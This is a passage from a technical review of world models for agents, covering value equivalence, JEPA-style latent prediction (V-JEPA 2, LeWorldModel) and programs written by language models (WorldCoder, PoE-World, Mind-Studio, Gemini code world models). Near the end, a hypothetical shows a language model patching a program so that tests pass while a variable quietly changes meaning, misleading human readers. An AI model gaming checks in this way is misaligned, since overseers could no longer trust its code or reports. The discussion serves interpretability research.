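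The idea behind this has a formal version. Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver proposed it in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. A model with rewards r and transitions p updates v as follows:

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

This update is the expected reward from one step of policy π, plus the discounted value of the state the agent reaches. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if the update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

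Suppose one of the models is the real environment, and the set of functions includes the true value v_π of each policy π. The environment's update for π leaves only v_π unchanged. The learned model's update gives the same result, so it leaves v_π unchanged too, and v_π is therefore also the value that the learned model assigns to π. Each policy then has the same value in both models, even if they differ in nearly everything else.

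A model can be much simpler than the environment and still be value equivalent to it. How much simpler depends on the chosen sets of policies and functions. If they include all policies and all functions, only a model with the true rewards and transitions is value equivalent. With fewer policies, the model can ignore more, but it then offers no guarantee for policies outside the set or if the reward changes.

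### Predicting embeddings: LeCun's case for JEPA

Yann LeCun's proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), needs neither a decoder nor a reward. An encoder E turns each frame into a vector, called an embedding. A predictor P takes the current embedding and an action and estimates the embedding of the next frame. The basic loss is the distance between the two:

‖ P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁) ‖²

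LeCun set out the idea in a 2022 position paper and has since restated the case for it with colleagues in papers including *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). *V-JEPA 2* argues that a scene contains both predictable things, such as the path of a moving object, and unpredictable ones, such as "the precise location of each blade of grass in a field". A model that predicts pixels has to account for the grass, but a JEPA's encoder can leave it out of the embedding, so the predictor never has to guess it. *LeWorldModel* describes the aim as "capturing the most relevant features needed to predict future states".

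The argument about grass works well against a model that must get each pixel right. It is weaker against a diffusion model, which only has to draw plausible grass, although drawing it still takes computation. The argument also doesn't show that unpredictable details are irrelevant. The place where an enemy will appear may be impossible to predict and still be the most important thing on the screen, but the basic loss doesn't distinguish it from the grass.

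A more immediate problem with the basic loss is collapse. If the encoder gives the same vector for every frame, the predictor only has to repeat that vector, and the loss is zero even though the vector contains no information about the frame. Dreamer doesn't have this problem because it is trained to reconstruct the frames, which is impossible from one constant vector. Predicting reward protects MuZero in the same way, as long as different states lead to different rewards. A JEPA needs some other safeguard, and much of the research on these models has been about finding one.

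### V-JEPA 2 and planning with a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 at Meta in two stages. In the first, it learned from video without actions. They used 22 million samples, with more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, plus the ImageNet collection of still images. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict the embeddings of the missing parts:

‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

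Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the full clip, and Δ marks where the missing patches belong. The target comes from Ē, a slowly updated copy of the encoder E whose weights are a moving average of E's. The stop-gradient operation sg prevents training from changing the target to fit the prediction. Without it, the quickest way to reduce the loss would be to move the prediction and target toward each other, most easily by making both the same constant for every clip.

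These measures work in practice, but they don't remove the collapsed solution, which would still have zero loss. Maes and colleagues point out that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why training avoids it.

In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder, which had a billion parameters, and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters to take actions into account. Because the encoder was frozen, the targets were fixed and couldn't collapse. The training data was less than 62 hours of recordings of a human-controlled robot arm, including failed attempts, with no rewards or task labels. The loss added the error of one-step predictions to the error of a two-step rollout, so that the predictor was trained partly with its own output as input.

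The researchers computed each action from the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening between frames. This method has the same weakness as Genie's inferred actions. If the arm pushes against something that won't move, the computed action is almost zero.

To plan, the system needs a picture of the goal. It encodes the picture, then uses the cross-entropy method to search for the actions that would bring its predicted embedding closest to the goal's. It draws many random action sequences, rolls each one out in the latent space and keeps the best few, then draws new sequences similar to those and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

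Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with one uncalibrated camera. In three reaching tasks, the gripper got to within 4 cm of its target. The arms could also grasp objects and put them somewhere else, but the researchers broke this longer task into parts by supplying two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner worked toward the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four.

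V-JEPA 2's latent state contains more numbers than the frame it encodes. A frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, and the encoder turns it into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 in total. The state is compressed only in the sense that the encoder can leave out information about the frame.

### LeWorldModel and a simpler defence against collapse

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and Maes and colleagues trained it on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder turns a frame of 150,528 numbers into 192. The encoder and predictor learn together from recorded frames and actions, with a loss that has two terms:

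L = ‖ ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁ ‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second spreads the embeddings of different frames into a standard bell-shaped cloud, with the same variance in every direction. SIGReg projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each one depart from a bell curve. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if every possible projection is a standard bell curve, the whole cloud has the intended shape. A constant encoder gets a large penalty because it puts every frame at the same point. Unlike a stop-gradient, this penalty makes collapse a bad solution to the training objective. Maes and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and found that it was the only setting that needed tuning. PLDM, the closest earlier method, has seven terms in its loss and six weights to adjust.

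The planner works much like V-JEPA 2's. In a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, it samples 300 action sequences, refines them up to 30 times, and looks five predictions ahead, which covers 25 steps in the environment. One plan can therefore require up to 45,000 predictions, and the whole search takes less than a second. GameNGen takes 40 milliseconds to remove the noise from a single frame, so the same search would take half an hour if it made one prediction at a time. Running predictions in parallel would shorten that considerably, but the difference helps explain why people who care about planning want a small state.

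Maes and colleagues' own comparison is with DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a large image encoder that others had already trained. LeWorldModel represents a frame with about 200 times fewer tokens and planned up to 48 times faster. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation World Model*, collected the published success rates:

| Task | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 74% | 96% |
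| Move a cube with a robot arm (3D) | 86% | 74% |
| Move a two-joint arm to a target | 79% | 86% |
| Walk through a door into another room | 100% | 87% |

LeWorldModel did worse on the cube, perhaps because the scene is visually more complex and its encoder had been trained on far fewer images. The result in the last row is surprising because walking between two rooms is the simplest of the four tasks. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg is the cause. The agent's position in the rooms is only two numbers, and this loss pushes them to spread into a cloud with far more dimensions.

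All four tasks are short. Maes and colleagues took each test goal from a recorded run, typically 25 steps after the start, so the planner never had to reach a distant one.

### The wall, the key and the door

Suppose someone repaints the walls of the key-and-door room before each episode, and the agent gets a reward for going through the door. The three kinds of training would treat the colour, the key and the door differently.

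A Dreamer-style model would keep the colour of the walls, because they fill most of the frame and getting them wrong would make the reconstruction much worse. It is more likely to lose the key. If the key covers 3 by 3 pixels of a 64 by 64 frame, it accounts for about 0.2% of the picture, and a model short of capacity could leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error. The reward term helps only once the agent has opened the door often enough for the model to connect the key with the reward. The door is large, so the model would keep it while it is in view. After the agent turns away, only h can record that the door is open, and the model will learn to store this there if the training sequences are long enough for the agent to turn back.

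MuZero's training would not reward keeping the colour of the walls, since repainting them changes neither the rewards nor the best action. The key does affect the values MuZero has to predict. If γ is 0.9, an agent that has the key and is three steps from the reward has a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, while an agent that has to fetch the key first and needs ten steps has a value of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The model can't predict both values from the same latent state, so that state has to record whether the agent has the key. It also has to record whether the door is open or locked, even when the door is out of view. But if the goal changed to "find the red wall", MuZero would have to learn its latent state again.

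A JEPA might well keep the colour, despite the argument about grass. The colour stays the same throughout an episode, so it is the easiest thing in the room to predict. It also differs between episodes, which helps satisfy an anti-collapse term that rewards variety. Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder to visualise LeWorldModel's embeddings, and early in training the pictures showed mostly features that change slowly. A JEPA would be much more likely to drop a wall that flickered at random.

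One of their experiments seems to point the other way, but it doesn't tell us what would happen in a room whose walls vary. They measured LeWorldModel's surprise, the gap between its prediction and what happened, when they changed an object's colour mid-run and when they moved the object to a random place. The move raised surprise significantly in all three environments, while the colour change had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. However, the encoder had probably seen each object in only one colour, in which case representing colour would not have helped it.

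JEPA training doesn't specifically favor keeping or dropping the key. If the encoder leaves it out, the rest of the embedding is just as easy to predict. Once the agent has picked up the key, no single frame shows that it did. LeWorldModel encodes each frame separately and gives its predictor at most three embeddings, which cover about 15 steps. After that, the predictor has no information about the key or the door behind the agent, much as GameNGen loses the door once it falls outside the context window. This limit is specific to LeWorldModel's design, and a JEPA with a longer memory could do better.

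### What prediction keeps and what control needs

LeWorldModel's poor result in the two rooms is odd because the agent's position could be read from its latent state as well as from that of PLDM, which planned better. Maes and colleagues tested this with probes, small models that try to read a fact from the latent state. The simplest kind reached a correlation of 0.996 on both models. Maes and colleagues conclude that the latent state held the information, and that the fault must lie in the dynamics or the planning.

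Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that we should expect gaps like this because what counts as a good latent state depends on its use. The paper is a single-author preprint with no new experiments. Its three propositions restate known results and are useful mainly because people who build world models often reason as if those results were false.

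An agent that has an exact belief state and knows the transition, observation and reward functions can predict any observation and work out the best action for any reward. Prediction and control can conflict only when the model has to leave something out. Every practical latent state leaves things out, so the designer has to choose which of the two to favor.

According to the second proposition, a latent state can be sufficient for prediction but not for control. Suppose the agent loses points if an alarm is on when the door opens. It can switch the alarm off, but neither the alarm nor the switch ever looks any different. A latent state could then predict every future frame perfectly without recording whether the alarm is on, and the agent couldn't decide whether to go back to the switch. A state can also be sufficient for control but not for predicting exact frames, for example if it leaves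 out the scuff mark on the wall.

This example is artificial, since most things that matter to an agent show up on camera sooner or later. In practice the bigger problem may be how the latent space is arranged. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel score a plan by how close its last embedding is to the goal's embedding. If the goal is a picture of the open door, an agent at the locked door without the key already has a quite similar view. To make progress it has to turn round and walk away, which makes the view less like the goal. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead would stay where it is, even if the embedding contained everything about the key. Kim writes that for planning, the distance between two latent states should reflect how hard it is to get from one to the other. The extra pictures that Assran and colleagues gave their robot seem to be a workaround for this problem.

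The third proposition is a broader form of the problem with unlabelled video. A model that has only watched what happens can't in general work out what would happen if someone acted differently. Kim lists four things that can help: recordings that include the actions, deliberate interventions, a state made of separate objects, and assumptions about causes. V-JEPA 2's second stage and Dreamer 4's 100 hours of labelled play are examples of the first.

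Keeping more information therefore does not make a latent state better. Kim recommends designing the state by starting from its use and asking what it has to preserve for that use and what it can discard. The tests should match the use too. Hiding an object and bringing it back tests memory, for example, but a probe does not test planning. Training a predictive state on rewards or values can make it more useful for control, as can shaping the latent space so that distances reflect the effort of getting from one state to another.

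Kim thinks Dreamer-style models have the stronger record in control so far, including on physical robots, while JEPA models have mostly shown that they learn good general features. Kim predicts that JEPA features will do well on probes but need several times more interaction data to match Dreamer on control, especially when rewards are rare. Kim would count this as refuted if researchers trained both kinds of model on the same video with the same computing power, and frozen JEPA features matched the Dreamer-style models after equal further training. That result would mean prediction alone is enough for that kind of task. Nobody seems to have run this comparison yet. LeWorldModel's result in the two rooms fits Kim's view, but only weakly. In the block-pushing task, LeWorldModel beat PLDM on both the probes and planning, so the two measures agreed there.

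Yuan and colleagues share Kim's worry about prediction, objecting that it preserves facts irrelevant to action and does nothing to arrange the latent space for planning. Their Representation World Model has no predictor. It encodes the current frame and the goal, draws a straight line between the two embeddings, and uses a small network to infer the action for each step along the line. During training, the network has to recover the actions that connected the two frames. This forces the encoder to arrange its space so that straight lines correspond to routes the agent can take, including the route through the door between two rooms. This training also prevents collapse, because the network could not recover different actions from a constant embedding.

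Without any search, this method succeeded in 95% of trials at pushing the block, 98% with the two-joint arm and nearly 100% on the other two tasks. Yuan and colleagues note that the earlier methods' figures come from other papers, so the comparisons are not controlled. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *stable-worldmodel* that at least five recent projects have each written their own version of the cross-entropy planner, so any difference between methods may come partly from the code. They add that the standard tests resemble the training data, so a model can score well without having learned how the environment works.

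Yuan and colleagues' model can propose a route to a goal, but it has no function that takes a state and an arbitrary action and returns the result. An agent in the key-and-door room could use the model to plan how to reach the open door, but not to predict what would happen if the agent tried the door without the key.

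## Symbolic models made of objects, rules and code

In a symbolic model, the state consists of named objects with properties and relations, and explicit rules determine how they change. This makes it easy to work out what happens when, for example, an agent tries a locked door without the key, because one of the rules covers that case. In most recent work, the rules are computer code written by a language model.

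### From object slots to whole programs

Researchers have tried several amounts of structure. The lightest version keeps a neural network but divides its latent state into slots, with one vector for each object instead of one for the whole scene. An encoder assigns parts of the image to slots, and a shared network updates every slot. A typical update is

zₖ′ = zₖ + f(zₖ, a, Σⱼ g(zₖ, zⱼ))

where g computes the effect of object j on object k, and f combines these effects with the action a. Since f and g are the same for all objects, a model trained on scenes with two boxes can also run with five. The contents of a slot are still unlabelled numbers, though, and training may split one object between two slots or merge two objects into one. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, credit object-based neural models with learning from raw perception, which their own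 system can't do, but say that this costs them data and makes them transfer less well.

The next step up is to express facts as predicates, which are named statements about objects that are either true or false, such as holding(agent, key). A neural network can estimate from an image whether each predicate is true. Researchers call such predicates grounded because the network connects each symbol to the image.

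Action rules describe how the state changes. Each rule has preconditions, the predicates that must be true for the action to work, and effects, the predicates that the action makes true or false. The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

The most complex symbolic models are whole programs, which can also count, do arithmetic and loop over objects. Earlier systems that learned programs used small languages designed for the purpose. Tang and colleagues argue that the approach will not be generally applicable until it works with general-purpose languages such as Python. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) finds that language models write world models across much of this range, from simple state machines and PDDL rules to full simulators.

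### The key-and-door room as rules and as code

At one moment, the predicates that are true in the key-and-door room might be:

- at(agent, 4, 2)
- facing(agent, east)
- in_front_of(agent, door)
- holding(agent, key)
- locked(door)

The rule for using the key is:

- Action: use_key
- Preconditions: holding(agent, key), in_front_of(agent, door), locked(door)
- Effects: open(door) becomes true and locked(door) becomes false

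A planner can work backwards from this rule. To make open(door) true, the agent must be holding the key, and to hold the key, it must first stand on the key's square. Fetching the key therefore counts as progress, whereas a planner that compares views with a goal picture, as V-JEPA 2's does, would count it as moving away from the goal.

The whole room fits in a short Python function. FLOOR is the set of 25 squares, and KEY and DOOR are fixed positions.

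```python
def step(pos, heading, has_key, door_open, action):
    (x, y), (dx, dy) = pos, heading
    ahead = (x + dx, y + dy)
    if action == "left": heading = (-dy, dx)
    if action == "right": heading = (dy, -dx)
    if action == "forward" and ahead in FLOOR: pos = ahead
    if action == "pick up" and pos == KEY: has_key = True
    if action == "use key" and has_key and ahead == DOOR: door_open = True
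    return pos, heading, has_key, door_open
```

The program can reach only 300 of the 400 combinations counted earlier. If the agent turns away from the open door for a thousand steps, door_open will still be true. The program leaves out scuff marks and wall colours.

The program would also need a separate observation function to turn the state into a picture, and another component to work out the state from camera images. Most of the systems described below receive the state, or a list of the visible objects, in symbolic form.

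### How a language model writes a world model

A person could write the function above in a few minutes. A system that has to learn it from experience goes through a loop:

1. The agent acts, perhaps at random, and records transitions (s, a, s′), usually with the rewards.
2. A language model receives some of the transitions, and sometimes a description of the environment, and writes a transition function.
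3. A computer runs the function on every recorded state and action, and compares its output with the recorded next state.
4. The language model receives the cases where the function failed or crashed, and revises the code.
5. The last two steps repeat until the function reproduces all the data or the budget runs out.
6. A planner uses the finished program to choose actions. If the agent then meets a transition that the program gets wrong, the loop can start again.

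In WorldCoder, the language model writes the simulator but does not have to simulate anything itself, which Tang and colleagues regard as the central idea. Each prediction is then an ordinary function call, so running the simulator takes very little compute.

*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), published a few months after WorldCoder, called such programs "Code World Models". Meta later used the name CWM for something else, a language model with 32 billion parameters. *Code World Model* (2026) explains that the model's developers trained it on records of Python programs running so that it would learn to simulate code.

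Repeated revision produces a tree of programs, and WorldCoder chooses which one to revise next by estimating each program's chance of leading to a perfect program. For a program that reproduces a fraction h of the data, this estimate starts as a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 5h and 1 + 5(1 − h). A program that gets 60% right starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57, and one that gets 50% right starts at Beta(3.5, 3.5), with a mean of 0.5. The system draws a random number from each distribution and revises the program with the highest draw. Every revision that falls short of perfection adds one to the second parameter. After three failures, the better program is at Beta(4, 6), with a mean of 0.4, so the system will usually revise the other one next.

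A program can reproduce all the recorded data and still be wrong. Suppose the agent in the room has only tried to use the key when it had one. A program without the condition "has_key and" would then fit every recorded transition, and a planner would send the agent straight to the door without the key. The mistake would show up only once the agent tried this and failed. A program can also be accurate on random play and still lead to bad decisions, as *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows for board games.

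Many planners can use the finished program. Monte Carlo tree search, a common choice, runs many simulated games from the current state. Each simulation follows moves that have done well or have rarely been tried. When it reaches a new state, the search estimates that state's value, for example by playing randomly to the end, and updates the average score of every move that led there. After a fixed number of simulations, the planner picks the move that looks best.

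### WorldCoder in grid worlds

Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the programs and tested WorldCoder on two kinds of grid world. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions, and the program also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Writing the program took about 400,000 tokens and cost about $15.

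GPT-4's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Sokoban, a 1982 game, and Tang and colleagues think this was an important reason for the speed. But familiarity with the rules was not enough to play well, since a language model that chose the moves directly solved only about 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder failed on levels with five or more boxes, which its developers attribute to the planner rather than the program.

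The second test used Minigrid, a set of small rooms with keys, doors, balls and boxes, much like the room in this report. Reward comes only at the end, so an agent could wander for a long time without learning what earns it. WorldCoder therefore requires its program to be optimistic as well as accurate, meaning that the program must predict that some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a reward. For example, an agent that has been told to open the door with the key, but has never found the key, might begin with a program that gives a reward for touching the key. That guess is wrong, but it leads the agent to the key. Without this requirement, WorldCoder could solve the harder rooms only if it had practised on easier ones first.

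All of this took place in fully visible worlds with no randomness. The environment supplied each state as a list of objects with their properties, such as whether a door was open and whether it was locked.

### PoE-World and a crowd of small programs

A single program gets harder to write and repair as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead had a language model write hundreds of small programs, which they call experts. One might set the player's horizontal speed to −2 when the player presses left on a platform, while another says only what happens when the player touches a skull. The model combines them as a weighted product:

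p(o′ | history, a) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(o′ | history, a)^θᵢ

Each expert is deterministic code. The system turns each expert's output into a distribution by putting most of the probability on the predicted value and a little on the others. An expert has no effect on properties it doesn't predict. The system fits the experts' weights θ to the data and deletes experts with very low weights.

Suppose one expert gives probability 0.9 to the agent moving forward and 0.1 to it staying put, while another gives 0.1 to moving and 0.9 to staying. If their weights are 1 and 0.5, the scores are 0.9 × √0.1 for moving and 0.1 × √0.9 for staying. The ratio is 3 to 1, so the model predicts a move with probability 0.75. A faulty expert's influence can be reduced gradually by lowering its weight, whereas a faulty line in a single program affects every prediction that uses it.

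Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross platforms, a rope and ladders to reach a key without touching a skull. The system started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, which is under a minute of play, and the Montezuma's Revenge demonstration earned no points. The system could then play up to 3,000 steps itself.

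| Method | Pong (−21 to 21) | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PPO, a standard model-free method, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

A score of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means that the agent picked up the key, a hard task that no other method in the comparison managed. But the planner was unreliable, succeeding in 5 of 9 tries in a separate count in the same work. In Pong, PoE-World still lost heavily, and PPO overtook it after somewhat more than a million steps.

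PoE-World's programs for Montezuma's Revenge ran to over 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and let the player fly around the map. PoE-World still predicted all the moving objects correctly in only 31% of random test frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

### Mind-Studio and the return of the single program

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes back to one program per game, which a language model writes in a single pass. Most recorded transitions show the player only walking, so the system first selects those in which something unusual happens, such as a collision or an object appearing. For each of these, it then keeps only the properties that changed. For Montezuma's Revenge, 279 shortened transitions took up as much of the prompt as 17 complete ones. The language model also gets a "skill file" that describes the objects, the actions and the fixed layout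 of the scene.

The researchers tested the programs on four Atari games by holding down one button for 8 or 16 frames and checking whether the program predicted the player's position to the exact pixel. In one set of runs on Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio got 48.7% of the chosen actions right, and PoE-World got 0.3%. The gap was much smaller on states from random play that neither system had learned from, where Mind-Studio got 16% and PoE-World got 5%. A language model that predicted the result without a program got 12%. In the shooting game Assault, Mind-Studio got 98% on states of this kind, and PoE-World got 33%.

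Better predictions did not help the agent get further in Montezuma's Revenge. In the runs with the 48.7% figure, the planner completed 5 of 8 subgoals whichever learned model it used. It also completed 5 when it could look ahead in the real game, so the planner itself was probably what limited progress. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the planner, the agent completed all 8 when it could look ahead in the real game but still only 5 with each of the three learned models, so a more accurate model would apparently have helped in that case. Dong and colleagues ran PoE-World's predictions through their own planner because PoE-World's was too slow in their set-up, so these results do not test the complete PoE-World agent.

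### Dice and hidden cards

A program that returns only one next state can't represent chance. Mind-Studio's programs have this limitation, and its developers blame it for some failures in which a move looked safe in the preview but an enemy then moved unexpectedly.

PoE-World can represent chance because it predicts distributions, but it treats each property of each object as independent, given the history. Suppose a key has a 10% chance of snapping in the lock. If it snaps, the door stays shut and the key disappears. The model could learn that the door opens and the key survives 90% of the time each. It would then assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the door opening and the key snapping together, which never happens. PoE-World therefore also learns hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes. Without them, the planner's successes in Montezuma's Revenge fell from 5 of 9 to 2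 of 9, although the accuracy of single predictions barely changed.

*One Life to Learn* (2025) applies a similar idea to a survival game, where the learned model assigns probabilities to a zombie's possible next moves. The method learns the rules from a single episode, with no reward or goal to guide exploration.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in ordinary language and records of five games played at random. Gemini wrote a program that models the game, and an automatic procedure turned each recorded transition into tests of the next state, the reward and the legal moves. Every function in these programs is deterministic. Randomness enters only through an extra "chance" player, which rolls dice or deals cards according to known odds.

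In card games, the player also has to estimate what it can't see. Computing the exact belief state can take exponentially long, so Gemini writes a second program, an inference function, that guesses a complete hidden history, including the cards dealt to the other players. The system checks the guess by replaying it through the world model. The guess is possible if the replay produces exactly the observations the player received. The planner then searches from many such guesses.

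This check shows that a guess is possible, but not that it is likely. In the earlier example with four squares in a row, the agent ended up fairly confident that it was at the eastern end, but an inference function that picked each of the three plain squares equally often would still pass every test. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that knowing which states are possible is already very informative in games, since the observations rule out nearly all states.

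The experiments used two kinds of training data. With an "open deck", the records include everyone's cards after the fact, so the tests can check hidden states directly. With a "closed deck", the records contain only what one player saw and did. The inference function then has to infer a hidden history from the observations, and the world model has to reproduce those observations from it, like the two halves of an autoencoder. The written rules make Gemini less likely to invent a meaningless hidden state that merely stores the observations.

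PoE-World has no hidden state. Instead, each expert can read the full history, so an expert for the door could check whether the player ever opened it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this design because a shared hidden variable would make the experts depend on one another. Adding a variable such as how long the player has been falling could mean rewriting every expert.

Lehrach and colleagues tested their system on ten games, including four they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them. The system learned correct programs for all five games that had no hidden information, two of which were new. Tree search using these programs played about as well as tree search using the games' real code, and it beat Gemini choosing its own moves in all five. Across all ten games, the system beat or matched Gemini in nine, and the exception in the open-deck tests was Hand of War, one of the new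 card games.

In gin rummy, the program still got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong after 500 calls to Gemini, and the inference function was right only a little over half the time. With a closed deck, the inference function's accuracy fell to about 10%. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the difficulty comes from the scoring, which has several stages with special cases. The system still beat Gemini at gin rummy, but mainly because Gemini played badly.

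### What symbols offer

The usual first argument for symbolic models is that they need few examples, and 50 actions, 1,000 frames or five games is far less data than neural world models use. This comparison makes the programs seem to need less information than they do, because the language model that writes them already contains a great deal of knowledge. The invented games are the best evidence that the method doesn't depend on recalling a particular game, but Gemini had the full written rules for them, and five games would have been much less informative without those rules.

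A program also gives the same result every time it runs from the same state with the same random choices, so a developer can replay a failure and find the line that caused it. Its state doesn't blur or fade over a long rollout, but a wrong rule also persists. Dong and colleagues found that an error of one frame in the player's position could grow into a large one by the end of a lookahead.

People can check and change the rules. To see what would happen if the door had no lock, a programmer can delete "has_key and" from the function above. Changing one fact in a neural network's weights without disturbing others is much harder.

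The last advantage is composition: rules learned separately also work in new combinations. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new map and more enemies. Without any new demonstration, PoE-World scored −13.7 in the first and reached the key in the second. PPO's score after 20 million steps fell from 17.0 in ordinary Pong to 1.3 in the altered version, a much larger drop than PoE-World's, but it was still well above PoE-World's score. They point out that composition does not require code. Neural networks can also have separate parts, as the slot models do, and a program can be one indivisible block.

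*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, however, that repeatedly writing and repairing simulators often takes a lot of computing. The amount varies widely. Lehrach and colleagues' system needed about four calls to Gemini for Leduc poker, a very small form of poker, and 144 for Hand of War.

### Manning's argument from language

Chris Manning, a prominent language-processing researcher, makes a more general case for symbols in the Latent Space podcast interview *Moonlake*. He was speaking for Moonlake AI, which builds interactive worlds using game engines, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

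Manning argues that a world model needs symbols to stay consistent and predict the results of actions minutes ahead. He bases this on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are fairly similar to ours. Chimpanzees see well, can plan and make simple tools, and have better short-term memory than we do, but humans understand and build far more. He attributes the difference to language, which gave humans a symbolic level for knowledge and reasoning. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he calls language a "cognitive tool", and he counts mathematics and programming languages as later tools of the same kind. These tools let people think in abstractions and follow long chains of cause and effect.

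According to Manning, Yann LeCun thinks that intelligence is basically visual and that language is only a low-bandwidth way for humans to communicate, far inferior to the video that reaches our eyes.

The comparison with chimpanzees supports the claim that symbols help with long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the world model itself should consist of symbols. People might use language to direct and check a model that is mostly non-symbolic, and someone who catches a ball doesn't seem to reason in words about its path. Chimpanzees get around forests and predict each other's behaviour without language, so they presumably have good world models of some kind.

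Manning's more practical argument is about efficiency. A word such as "professor" summarises much that a network would otherwise have to extract from pixels, and he suggests that working at this level of abstraction might need five orders of magnitude less data. He calls this a bet and accepts that enough video might eventually solve the problem under certain assumptions. He also considers JEPA a reasonable line of research. One interviewer asked why a machine shouldn't learn its own abstractions instead of using human ones, and the best answer may be that people can read the human ones.

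### Could people inspect such a model?

Tang and colleagues list inspection among the benefits of code, since programming languages are meant for humans to read. For some researchers, this is the main reason to want a symbolic model. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of goal-directed systems, proposes synthesising "standalone world-models". Longterm Wiki's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, which lists a grant for the project, describes the aim as "powerful, easily interpretable world-models". Ruthenis hopes this will lead to a technical solution to the risk from artificial general intelligence, even if giving AI systems the right goals is extremely hard and there is only one chance to succeed. People could use a readable world model to look up what a plan was expected to lead to, without having to trust the system's own explanation.

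The plan depends on automatically finding such a model for a world far more complicated than an Atari game. One reason for hope is that a useful world model has to be easy to revise when new evidence arrives, which favours models made of parts that can be changed separately and reused. People also find such models easier to read. PoE-World's experts are a small example. Tang and colleagues wanted to go further and have WorldCoder build a library of routines to share between environments, but left that to future work.

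A symbolic model can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is easy to read. A single PoE-World expert is easy to follow, but the model's prediction depends on how hundreds of experts overlap and how they are weighted. A model of a city or a company might have millions of lines of code, so people would need tools to search and summarise it, and they would have to trust those tools.

When a language model writes the world model, the concepts in the program could still drift away from human ones, even though the language model learned its concepts from human text. Suppose the agent sometimes finds the door already unlocked. In the synthesis loop, the language model could repair the program by setting has_key to true in those episodes. Every prediction about the door would then be right, and the program would pass if the tests didn't check what the agent was carrying. But has_key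 would now mean "the door will open", and the name would mislead a person reading the code.

Lehrach and colleagues' closed-deck experiments may contain a mild case of this. At Hand of War, the programs played better when the tests could not check hidden states. The researchers guess that this was because Gemini could invent a simpler state than the real game's. A simpler state helps with playing, but it would mislead anyone who assumes that the program's variables correspond to the real cards. Testing individual variables would help, although someone would have to know the right values.

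### Who chooses the vocabulary?

A symbolic model can only describe what its vocabulary covers, and in most of the experiments above people chose that vocabulary. WorldCoder received doors with a "locked" field. PoE-World relied on an object detector that its developers had to adapt by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games. Mind-Studio's skill file can include the positions of the walls. In Montezuma's Revenge, the main language model's programs predicted the player's next position correctly in 46% of test transitions with that file and 24% without it. If a robot's designers leave "slippery" out of the vocabulary, the model can't form a correct rule for a wet floor, however often it revises its rules.

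A learner can invent predicates that its original vocabulary lacks. Suppose the vocabulary for a room with a key and a door includes the positions of things but not whether the door is locked. The agent pushes the door twice in what looks like the same state, and the door opens only the second time. No rule about positions can explain both results, so the learner has reason to add a new predicate P. It can then look for a definition that makes the results predictable, such as "P becomes true when the agent uses the key at the door". The learner keeps P if it improves the predictions or shortens the plans.

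Several projects are working on parts of this. Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention robotics research that combines visual perception with symbolic reasoning, including VisualPredicator, which learns predicates for planning. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The agent is given the available actions but not their effects. It infers the objects' types, properties and relations itself, and tracks its uncertainty about each object. Alongside its Python model, it keeps notes in ordinary language on mechanics it has only partly worked out. *BWM-Forge* (2026) describes a system that starts from video. It proposes a mechanism, builds a program, and revises it where the simulation differs from the recording.

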